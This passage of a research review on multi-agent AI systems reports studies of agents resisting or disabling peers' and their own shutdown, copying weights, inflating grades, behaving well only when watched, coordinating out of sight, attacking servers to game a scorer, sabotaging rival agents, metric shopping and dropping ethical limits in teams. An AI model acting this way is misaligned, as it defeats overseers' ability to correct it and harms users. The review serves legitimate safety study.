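Kim and colleagues also proposed that adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when it succeeds more often. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 new cases.

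The statistical support for the 45% rule is weaker than this suggests. Each of the 16 cases used only 20 tasks, and the researchers compared a single agent with whichever of the four team designs did best. The rule rests on an interaction between single-agent performance and the number of agents, which is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. The researchers call the rule robust partly because the effect of single-agent performance remains significant after that correction. But that effect only means that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for teams.

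Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test of the rule in customer service. A single agent handled about half of the roughly 7,950 simulated conversations. In the rest, one agent talked to the customer, another operated the database and a third advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on its tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical cost.

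This is strong evidence against that particular team but weaker evidence against teams in general. The agent that made the plans could not see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the changes it ordered did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run it on the full experiment. Replacing the model that played the customer also turned one tie into a 10-point advantage for the team. The missing tool descriptions are still instructive because the fault came directly from the division of labour, and a single agent would have had the descriptions of its own tools.

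### What a team loses when it passes messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to show that any division of labour has this drawback. Let C be everything a single agent has read and worked out, and let M be the messages a team produces from the same material. All the information M contains about the right answer comes from C, so M cannot contain more of it than C does, and a summary will usually contain less. An agent that has all of C and uses it perfectly can therefore always do at least as well as a team that has only M.

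They tested the idea on questions that require combining several facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. With 500 tokens of reasoning each, single agents averaged 39.0%, a debating pair 38.0% and a team that worked step by step 37.6%. Teams did better only at 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully.

The argument assumes that one agent can use a long text perfectly. Language models often overlook a relevant passage among many irrelevant ones, so a team that filters the material first may do better than one agent that reads everything. The argument also assumes that one agent can have all of C, which is false if each agent has access to records that the others are not allowed to see.

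*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six programs that automatically design teams of agents with a simpler method, in which one model answers five times and takes a majority vote. The vote was usually as good or better, and the teams cost up to ten times as much. In the automatic designs, the researchers found agents with different titles doing the same work, and teams that in practice just took the same five-answer vote. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the strongest models did gain from a team.

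The same researchers then invented a task that suited teams, which was to work out from long tables of share prices when each of several investors could have reached a given profit. Experts designed a team by hand in which some agents extracted the figures and others did the calculations. It did better for its cost than the automatically designed teams on every model they tried, and better than voting on all but GPT-4o. Ordinary program code, rather than another agent, assigned the work and compared the final results. People had therefore supplied the part that the automatic designs got wrong, so we can learn little from this success about whether agents would find such a division of labour on their own.

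Adding agents has further drawbacks. In the agent-scaling study, one agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centrally directed team 27.7, and a team that combined direction with peer discussion 44.3. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, made up 1.8% of cases in the centrally directed teams and 12.4% in the combined ones. But central direction also reduced the cases in which an agent forgot something already established, from between 15.8% and 25.2% for a single agent to 8.3%. One model's performance peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly puts the most token-efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, though token use doesn't measure the quality of the result.

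A fixed budget can be spent on a larger team or on one agent that thinks for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyzes this choice mathematically. A team is most likely to outperform a single agent when extra thinking no longer helps the single agent much and the team members' errors overlap little.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Anthropic tested groups in which no agent starts with all the facts, using a design psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts that the others did not, and together these favoured the right option. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model.

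Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because their discussions kept returning to what everyone already knew. Like people in groups, the agents failed to mention their private facts or stopped pressing them once the others seemed to agree.

A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If information counts as a resource, then even the Mythos 5 groups had no ability beyond that of one well-informed agent, and dividing the facts only handicapped them. But often the facts can't easily be pooled. Two companies, for example, may each have an agent with confidential records that neither company will fully share. Together, the agents can reach a conclusion that neither would reach from its own records, and the relevant measure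 is how much of the fully informed agent's performance they can recover.

The gap between 36% and 85% is also evidence that how well a group pools information depends on the model. Every group in the experiment had the same complementary facts, but only those running on Mythos 5 could reliably use them. A group whose mix of skills produces no new abilities today may therefore gain some when its owner upgrades the model, even if each agent knows only what it knew before. The experiment does not show whether the improvement came from generally better reasoning or from a greater willingness to contradict the majority.

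### Specialists that are dangerous only together

Complementary skills matter to AI safety chiefly because people fear that several agents, each harmless by itself, could do something dangerous together. Reid and colleagues are concerned, among other things, about groups of agents acquiring abilities that no individual agent has and that nobody responsible for the agents approved. A simple example shows why the fear is reasonable. Suppose a dangerous project has three stages, and each of three specialists succeeds 90% of the time at its own stage and 10% of the time at the others. Any one of them alone would complete the project in 0.9% of attempts, so a laboratory that tested them separately would pass all three as safe. Working together, with each handling its own stage, they would complete it in 73% of attempts.

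This calculation ignores the difficulty of passing work along. If each of the two handovers fails one time in five, the team's success rate drops to 47%, the same as a generalist that succeeds at each stage 78% of the time. The threat from specialists thus depends on how far they outperform the best available generalist and how much they lose in communication. If failed attempts do no harm to the project and success is easy to recognise, one specialist making a hundred tries would succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Dangerous projects rarely allow this, because failures use up materials and attract attention.

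There is little direct evidence that complementary skills give a group of agents new abilities. In Jones and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which split harmful tasks between two models, a person did the planning. The agents in the finance teams did divide the labour, but they were general-purpose models with different assignments, so any of them could have done another's job. The July agents also took on different roles, but most were copies of one model. None of these cases involved agents that lacked each other's skills and worked out for themselves how to combine them.

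The main reply to this fear is that a single agent can take on many specialities. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to replace a team of specialists with one agent that consults a library of written skills. This agent performs about as well as the team and uses far fewer tokens. Once the library grows past a certain size, however, the agent starts to choose the wrong skill, especially when several are similar. Organising the skills into a hierarchy lets the library grow larger before this happens. If most specialists are the same general model with different instructions, an evaluator can find out what they could do together by giving one copy all of the instructions and tools.

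This reply works less well for skills that instructions cannot convey. For example, no written guide would give a language model the abilities of a model trained on millions of protein sequences. An agent could still call the protein model as a tool, but then it is unclear whether the pair is one agent with a tool or a group of two. Safety evaluators don't need to settle that question, because they have to test the combination either way.

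A harder obstacle arises when the tools, data and permissions belong to different organisations, because no evaluator can assemble them all for one agent. An evaluator could still build harmless stand-in tasks with the same structure, then compare a group of real specialists with the best generalist, given every tool, at the same total cost. If the generalist performed about as well, developers could learn most of what they need from testing single agents with generous access. If it did much worse, separate safety tests of the specialists would miss an ability that only the group has.

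## How a group can come to pursue a goal that none of its members was given

In the simplest case, a group departs from what its members want because of the way it counts their votes.

### A vote that overrules the voters

Suppose a company uses three agents to review software before release. They must say whether someone has tested the program, whether someone has authorised its release, and whether to deploy it. All three accept the company's rule to deploy only if the program is both tested and authorised.

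| | Tested? | Authorised? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's own answers are consistent. If the company counts the votes on deployment, it does not deploy the program. If it counts the votes on testing and authorisation and then applies the rule, it deploys the program even though two of its three reviewers voted against deployment.

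Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that if a procedure treats all voters alike and decides all questions in the same way, some combination of consistent voters will lead it to contradict itself or leave a question open. To avoid both, a group must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit see this as one reason to credit groups with attitudes of their own.

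The dilemma can be common. If three agents answer the questions about testing and authorisation by tossing coins, it arises about 9% of the time, rising towards 25% in very large groups. A slight lean towards yes makes it much more common. Suppose 101 agents each say yes to each question 60% of the time, independently. Only about 36% of them will favour deployment, but a group that votes on the two questions separately will deploy about 96% of the time. Copies of one model will face the dilemma less often because they tend to give the same answers.

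Overruling the members can be right. Suppose the program really is tested and authorised, and each agent judges each of those two questions correctly 60% of the time. Voting on the premises then nearly always gives the right result, while voting directly on deployment nearly always gives the wrong one.

One surprising deployment also doesn't show that the group has a goal. The group would start to look as if it had one if it kept releasing programs that most of its reviewers would hold back, even after the company replaced the reviewers. But an engineer could quickly end the pattern by changing which column is counted, so the environment view explains this case best.

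### Sellers who maximise something neither of them wants

A group can also settle on an objective without voting, through its members' reactions to one another. Jørgensen and colleagues mention pollinating insects and flowering plants as a possible collective agent whose members have different objectives. A small market shows how this can work.

Two firms each let an agent choose how many units to sell. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. If the agents sell q1 and q2 units, their profits are

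q1(12 − q1 − q2) and q2(12 − q1 − q2)

Seller 1's best choice is (12 − q2)/2, and seller 2's is (12 − q1)/2. If they start from zero and take turns choosing their best response, they gradually settle at 4 units each. Along the way, they keep increasing this quantity:

F = 12(q1 + q2) − q1² − q2² − q1q2

| Move | q1 | q2 | F | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Seller 2 | 6 | 3 | 45 | 27 |
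| Seller 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 47.25 | 33.75 |
| Seller 2 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 47.81 | 30.94 |
| Where they settle | 4 | 4 | 48 | 32 |

F equals seller 1's profit plus terms that depend only on q2, so when seller 1 changes its output, F changes by exactly as much as seller 1's profit. The same is true of seller 2, which is why F rises at every move. F differs from each seller's profit and from their combined profit, which would be highest at 3 units each. In 1996 the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the name "potential games" to games that have such a function.

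An observer can use F to predict what the pair will do after a change. If the government taxes seller 1 by 3 per unit, the observer can subtract 3q1 from F and find the new maximum, where the sellers will settle: 2 units for seller 1 and 5 for seller 2. If the government bans seller 1, seller 2 expands from 4 units to 6, which again maximises F under the new constraint. By Dennett's rule, it is reasonable to say that the pair has the goal of maximising F, though neither agent has ever represented F or would care about it.

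Many interactions have no such function. If one agent wins when two agents' choices match and the other wins when they differ, each keeps switching in response to the other and no quantity rises steadily. Language models also don't reliably choose their best response, so an observer would have to find any such objective in real agents by experiment. There is some evidence that interaction changes their preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that it can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or overturn what the individual models prefer. The effects varied nonlinearly with group size, so a test on five agents doesn't reliably predict how fifty will behave.

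### Agents that protect one another

Agents with different tasks may share a subgoal. In July 2026, learning how the scorer worked was a subgoal for most of the agents on OpenAI's message board, whatever their tasks were. Many tasks also share the subgoal of staying in operation, since an agent can't finish its work if it is shut down. An agent that relies on others has a similar reason to keep them running.

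*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether agents would act to protect each other, using eight models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In each of six scenarios, one agent had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held its weights (the numbers that define a trained model). If the agent did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down or deleted. Nobody told the agent to prevent this. Company files or a stored memory only described how well it had worked with the other model in the past.

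All eight models protected their peers at least some of the time. They inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to another server, or behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical. The models protected even peers with a record of poor cooperation, though less often.

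Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of a peer and in 1% when it did not. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were switched off, its peer would "lose its partner". The Gemini 3 Pro comparison comes closer to testing for a group effect than the high rates of peer protection do, because the behaviour changed when the researchers added a peer.

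One objection is that such experiments prompt models to behave dramatically. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal. Without that language, the risk fell almost to zero. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who led the research on peer preservation, replies that her team's prompts did not include such language. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights when it ran in software that companies use to build agents. Still, the scenarios used a fictional company and a written summary in place of a real working relationship.

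*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, supports the direction of the result more than its size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points in some cases. When Potter and colleagues reran their original setup on that model, they also got different numbers from those they had published. Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Given these differences, the 99.7% figure is uncertain.

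The replication also replaced the endangered model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, agents protected the person about as much as another AI. This counts against the idea that AI systems feel loyalty to their own kind. It fits better with one explanation Potter and colleagues consider, that safety training teaches models to avoid harm and they apply the lesson too broadly. But neither team has identified the cause.

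Only one agent acted in each of these trials, and the peer existed mainly as a name in a file. The trials show that a single agent can adopt a goal nobody assigned it when it learns that another agent is at risk. A developer could find this tendency by testing agents one at a time, as the researchers did, so the adding-up view explains it well.

A group can come to pursue such a goal when its agents supervise one another. Suppose a failing agent stays in service only if all five of its reviewers inflate its grade, and each does so 80% of the time. If the reviewers decide independently, the agent survives 33% of the time. If they are copies of one model and all find the same reason to be lenient, it could survive close to 80% of the time. Such a system would tend to keep its members running.

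### Organisations that lose their members' scruples

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared teams of agents with single agents on the same tasks. They built a consultancy, in which agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed each other to produce a proposal for a client. They also built a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents.

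The ten consulting tasks came from real enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer lending, and the most profitable approach was to charge higher rates to people with poor credit. In one of the two software tasks, a team had to recommend news articles when the false ones attracted more readers. In the other, a team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending one home.

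A language model graded the consulting proposals from 0 to 1 for business value and for ethics, using a scale based on the published constitution that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. On the lending task, a single Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target the profitable borrowers and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents running on the same model scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Shen and colleagues report that the team planned to find customers in low-income areas and sell them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance.

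Refusals explain part of the gap. When an agent working alone refuses, the task ends and the grader gives the agent full marks for ethics. In the organisation, the other agents stopped emailing the one that refused and continued the task without it. If each agent in a group of five independently refused half the time, and the group stopped only when all five refused, it would stop about 3% of the time. So a group may act like its most willing members even if no agent becomes more willing.

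When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, however, most of the gap remained. The single agents' advantage in ethics fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original scale of 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap between single agents and teams, although their ratings agreed only moderately with the grader's (a correlation of 0.57).

The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that the division of labour was responsible. An agent assigned financial projections worked on those and did not consider how the whole proposal would affect borrowers. In the software teams, no agent kept track of the ethical side of the task. Agents that did raise concerns often got no answer or were left out of later messages. The commentary *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar informal trial, in which a team gradually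 formed a false picture of its own organisation, while a single agent given the same scenario did not. Its author suspects that the agents kept too closely to their job descriptions.

The client had asked for the business aim in all of these tasks, so the teams did not invent it. They dropped a limit that the single agent had placed on it. An observer would predict a team's proposal better by assuming that its goal was to "maximise the client's profit" than to "help the client without hurting people", even though every agent in the team had learned the second aim in training. Dropping a limit is a weaker effect than inventing a goal, but it could do as much harm.

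The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave similar results to Opus 4.1, but the gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Shen and colleagues describe as specifically tested for safety as an agent. It was also smaller with other companies' models, which began with lower ethics scores and so had less room to fall. Flat, hierarchical and random patterns of communication made little difference, and adding a review step alone did not close the gap. In this setting, improving the individual model seems to have narrowed the gap more than rearranging the organisation did, which fits poorly with both the group-level view and the environment view. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a single agent's good behaviour does not carry over to a team.

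### Will swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson makes a stronger prediction, that swarms acting outside their operators' control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

How a group forms depends on which agents seek help. An ambitious goal takes more computing power and access than a modest one, so an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and try to recruit others. Suppose 10% of agents have ambitious goals and get stuck 80% of the time, while the rest get stuck 10% of the time. The ambitious agents then make up about 47% of those looking for help. If better models later get stuck on only 1% of modest tasks and 60% of ambitious ones, the ambitious share rises to 87%.

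Drift happens inside a swarm. Agents occasionally pick up new goals, and an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to seek influence over the others, so ambitious goals may spread further. Anderson calls this part of the argument more speculative.

Selection acts on swarms when operators shut down or disrupt some of them, by design or by accident. The survivors are likely to be harder to detect and more persistent, and Anderson infers that they will also be more ambitious. Accounts of such incidents may later enter the training text for new models and make swarms more likely with each generation, though he doesn't expect a large effect.

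Anderson calls the July incident mixed evidence. The agents looked for others mainly after getting stuck, as formation predicts. But they were stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, which can happen to agents with modest goals, and all of these agents had the same modest goal of passing a test. The incident supports the claim that stuck agents form groups, but it can't show that ambitious agents are overrepresented among them, since none of the agents had ambitious goals.

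He says the swarm's goal did not drift and remained the unambitious one of getting the answers to its evaluation. According to the investigators' later account, the agents' final aim did stay modest, but their intermediate aims grew until they were trying to control another company's servers. Nobody tested whether control had become a goal in itself, which could have been done by giving every agent a passing score and seeing whether the attack stopped.

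The incident also suggests a factor that works against drift. An idea spreads more easily when the agents that receive it can use it. Almost every agent could use information about the scorer, whereas one agent's private ambition would have been no use to the others. If this is typical, swarms will converge on aims that serve many members. Those could include gaining access and computing power, which would be worrying, but they would also include many mundane aims.

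The selection argument is the one least closely connected to the events of July. Selection requires something to pass from one swarm to the next. Anderson's example of persistence is the new message board that appeared soon after OpenAI erased the first, but the agents on it were new copies that had not read the old messages. They probably rebuilt the board because they had the same habits and the same kind of tasks. The agents of 19 July are a better example because they used material that the earlier swarm had left behind.

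Persistence and ambition are also different qualities. A swarm that used little computing time and avoided attention might outlast one that tried to take over servers. Anderson's conclusion holds only if ambitious goals do more to help agents persist than to make them conspicuous, and nobody has measured either effect.

### Deference learned in training

A less dramatic explanation is that agents take on a group's aims because developers have trained them to take orders from other agents. Companies increasingly train models to work as subagents, which do part of a task for a coordinating agent and report back. In this training, the coordinating agent's instructions are usually worth following, so a model could easily learn to follow other agents in general.

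Anderson considers this explanation of the July incident the less worrying possibility. A habit learned from one kind of training should be easier to remove than a general strategy of recruiting allies, which a model might learn from any training that rewards success on hard tasks.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Some copies had used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson judges this less serious than the OpenAI case and thinks Anthropic's way of training subagents is probably similar to OpenAI's. If so, the two cases may have the same cause; otherwise, more than one kind of training can lead to unsanctioned coordination.

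Deference can explain how a goal spreads through a group, but it doesn't explain where the goal came from. In July, agents that were stuck came up with the idea of studying the scorer without a coordinator assigning it to them. Only a quarter of the sampled agents mentioned an assignment in their written reasons for joining the attack, which also suggests that deference played a fairly small part. But agents may have learned to defer without writing it down as a reason, so deference could have played a larger part than this count suggests.

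An experiment could test whether subagent training makes agents defer to other agents. A developer would train two versions of one model, only one of them with subagent training, and give both the same tasks. Each agent would then receive a request from an unknown agent to drop its task and do something else. If the version without subagent training nearly always refused and the other often agreed, deference would be a good explanation for much of what happened in July. The developer should also vary whether the request would help the agent with its own task, because an agent that accepts only useful requests is cooperating for its own reasons rather than deferring.

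### Agents that would each accept an off switch

In the last route, a group of agents escapes human control even though each agent would accept that control if it were acting alone. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that this can happen even when all the agents want the same thing as the person in charge.

They start from a model of one agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. The agent can act at once, ask a human first, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much good or harm its action would do. The human does know, so an agent that asks will usually avoid a harmful action. But the human sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that is confident enough in its own judgement will therefore prefer to act. If it expects a benefit of μ with standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent is willing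 to ask as long as

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5. When choosing between an action worth 1 and one worth 0, a human with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. Both agents want the firm to make money. Each expects a profit of 0.48 from its own campaign and a loss of 0.48 from the other, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the profit is 40% of what campaign 1 would earn alone plus 60% of what campaign 2 would earn alone. Each cell below gives the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

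| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is not an option, each agent prefers to ask, because asking gives it an expected 0.49 rather than 0.48. Agrawal and colleagues call this individual corrigibility. When both campaigns are possible, the only stable outcome is for both agents to launch without asking. The manager might choose to run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money, so agent 1 launches to rule that out. Agent 2 reasons the same way about campaign 1. Both expect to do worse than if they had both asked (−0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40).

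The formula shows why the agents stop being willing to ask. Once agent 2 is going to launch, agent 1's decision changes the result only by 0.4 times the profit from campaign 1 minus 0.4 times the profit from campaign 2. Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The shared budget has reduced agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain, so agent 1 no longer sees enough reason to consult anyone.

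The problem disappears if the total profit is just the sum of the profits from the two campaigns. Agent 1 then contributes only the profit from campaign 1, regardless of agent 2, so an agent that would ask when alone will also ask when other agents are present. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents and almost any beliefs. But a small interaction between the campaigns' profits can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns earns a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to contribute 0.55, which is over the limit.

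The proof assumes that the agents decide at the same time, can't communicate, and can override the human manager. It also assumes that each knows what the other believes and that neither learns anything before deciding. The most important assumption is that the manager makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the best option, asking could never turn out worse than acting, whatever the agents believed. The failure therefore arises when the agents distrust both each other's plans and the manager's judgement.

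The result is an existence proof, so it does not show how often real groups would behave this way. The example involves no language models, and its margins are as small as 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the agents' actions, and they regard simple addition as the exception. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe to remain corrigible.

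The definition of a corrigible group is also strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait and consult their governments, each side gets 6 points, and if both act at once, each gets 3. Either outcome is stable, since a system that expects the other to act does better by acting too. The group counts as incorrigible because the bad outcome is possible, even though systems that expected each other to wait would never reach it. Communication might help them form that expectation, but it might also let one system promise to wait and then act, so Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether it would make the group safer.

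## How competition and access to resources change what groups do

Many agents will work for owners who compete with each other, or will have to compete for something themselves. Suppose a company rewards each agent for doing better than the rest:

reward = own score − average score of the others

When two agents are each rewarded for the difference between their own score and their rival's, destroying one of the rival's points is worth as much as earning one. If an agent can either earn 3 points by working or give up 1 point to destroy 5 of its rival's, sabotage brings a reward of 4 and work brings 3. An agent rewarded only for its own score would never choose sabotage, because it would lose a point.

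The incentive to attack one particular rival shrinks as the group grows. With four agents, destroying 5 of one rival's points lowers the rivals' average by about 1.7, so the attacker, who loses 1 point by doing it, gains only 0.7 relative to that average. Sabotage that takes 5 points from every rival still gains the attacker 4. Larger groups also allow alliances, in which two agents spare each other and work against the rest.

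Developers may create such incentives without meaning to. Anderson thinks some may train groups of agents by estimating how much each one contributed and rewarding it accordingly. An agent could then gain by free-riding, claiming credit for others' work or making its own work hard to copy. He argues that adding a model to watch for this behaviour would not solve the problem, because training would then favour subtler forms of it.

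Competition also keeps changing the problems that agents face, because a losing rival, unlike a fixed obstacle, looks for a new response. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), is the classic demonstration. In it, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned it when they could see any hider. Neither team earned reward for using the objects.

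The hiders first learned to run away, then to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. The seekers then found they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known their simulator allowed. Finally, the hiders locked the boxes in place too. The sequence took hundreds of millions of games. These were skills of individual agents rather than of a group, but they arose because each side kept giving the other new problems to solve.

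### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much faster escalation among language-model agents. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program, which ran on a shared server, each in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model tested. It had already seen similar behaviour in real use.

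These agents clashed because their orders were incompatible and at most one of them could succeed. Nobody had rewarded them for beating each other. Hammond and colleagues had warned of this kind of conflict, in which each agent serves its owner faithfully but the owners want different things.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised their own programs. As in hide-and-seek, each side adapted its tactics to the other's. But no training took place during the episodes, so the agents already had the necessary skills, and facing an opponent was enough to prompt them to use those skills.

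Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, some ended when all but one gave up, and others ended in a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With 120 episodes per model, that gap is too large to be chance. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes they left with the code, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in.

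The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic counts as truces some episodes in which an agent won by force and only later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate does not simply rise with other abilities, and that more capable models can use force more quickly.

In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the matter with a tournament, comparing how fast the program ran in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

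The three agents ended up following the rule that the fastest version wins, which no user had given them. An observer could predict the outcome better from that rule than from any one agent's orders. The result was peaceful, but two of the three users lost their projects in a contest they didn't know about.

A lockout gives one of the three users what they asked for, while a truce in which the agents wait for a human gives none of them what they asked for before time runs out. A developer that scored agents only on finishing the job would therefore reward the lockout, and training on that score could make agents more aggressive even though nobody had told them to compete.

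The results partly fit the group-level view, since an agent working alone would have had no one to sabotage or disguise itself from. But the same orders on the same kind of server led to truces with one model and lockouts with others, which fits the adding-up view. Anthropic could test how much the agents' responses to each other contributed by replacing two of the three with a simple script that keeps restoring the Python version. If the remaining agent escalated just as far, a persistent obstacle would be enough to explain the sabotage.

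### Resources that everyone can exhaust

In another experiment, Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computing system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them, about one in 20,000.

A simple model shows why sensible agents might do this. Suppose n agents compete for slots with a total value of V, each request costs c, and each agent's share of the slots equals its share of the requests. An agent that doubles its requests nearly doubles its share if the others do nothing, so the others follow. When no agent can gain by sending more or fewer, the total number of requests is

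(n − 1)V / (nc)

With ten agents, the requests cost 90% of what the slots are worth, yet each agent still gets a tenth of the slots, as it would have if all ten had asked once. Because c is in the denominator, the total number of requests becomes very large when each one costs almost nothing, as it does for a computer program.

The agents flooded the queue without needing a common purpose or any contact beyond the queue, because they had the same model and the same problem and found the same bad solution. Anthropic also saw this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

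Earlier studies of shared resources used slower games. In GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons, and the fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to that limit. Each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each took 12, 40 tons would be left after the first month and 20 after the second, and even after doubling there would be too few for everyone to take 12 in the third. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake or ruined a similar resource, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs.

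Piatti and colleagues found that agents overused the resource more when they couldn't talk to each other. Agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Those models are now old, so we probably can't infer much about current ones from the low survival rates. The finding about conversation is more useful because the researchers removed conversation while leaving the lake unchanged.

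Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether more capable models share resources better. Curvo and colleagues repeated GovSim in 2025 with additional models and found that strong models in a mixed group could lead weaker ones to behave more sustainably. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested a related game in which agents pay into a common pot and can pay to punish those who don't. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, struggled to cooperate, while some conventional models kept contributions high.

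Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on common rules might prevent problems like the flooded queue, although it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. The same forum could be harmful in a market.

### Sellers that stop competing

Hammond and colleagues call it "collusion" when agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Anthropic tested for it with a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold the same product. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. Customers in this game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down almost to cost.

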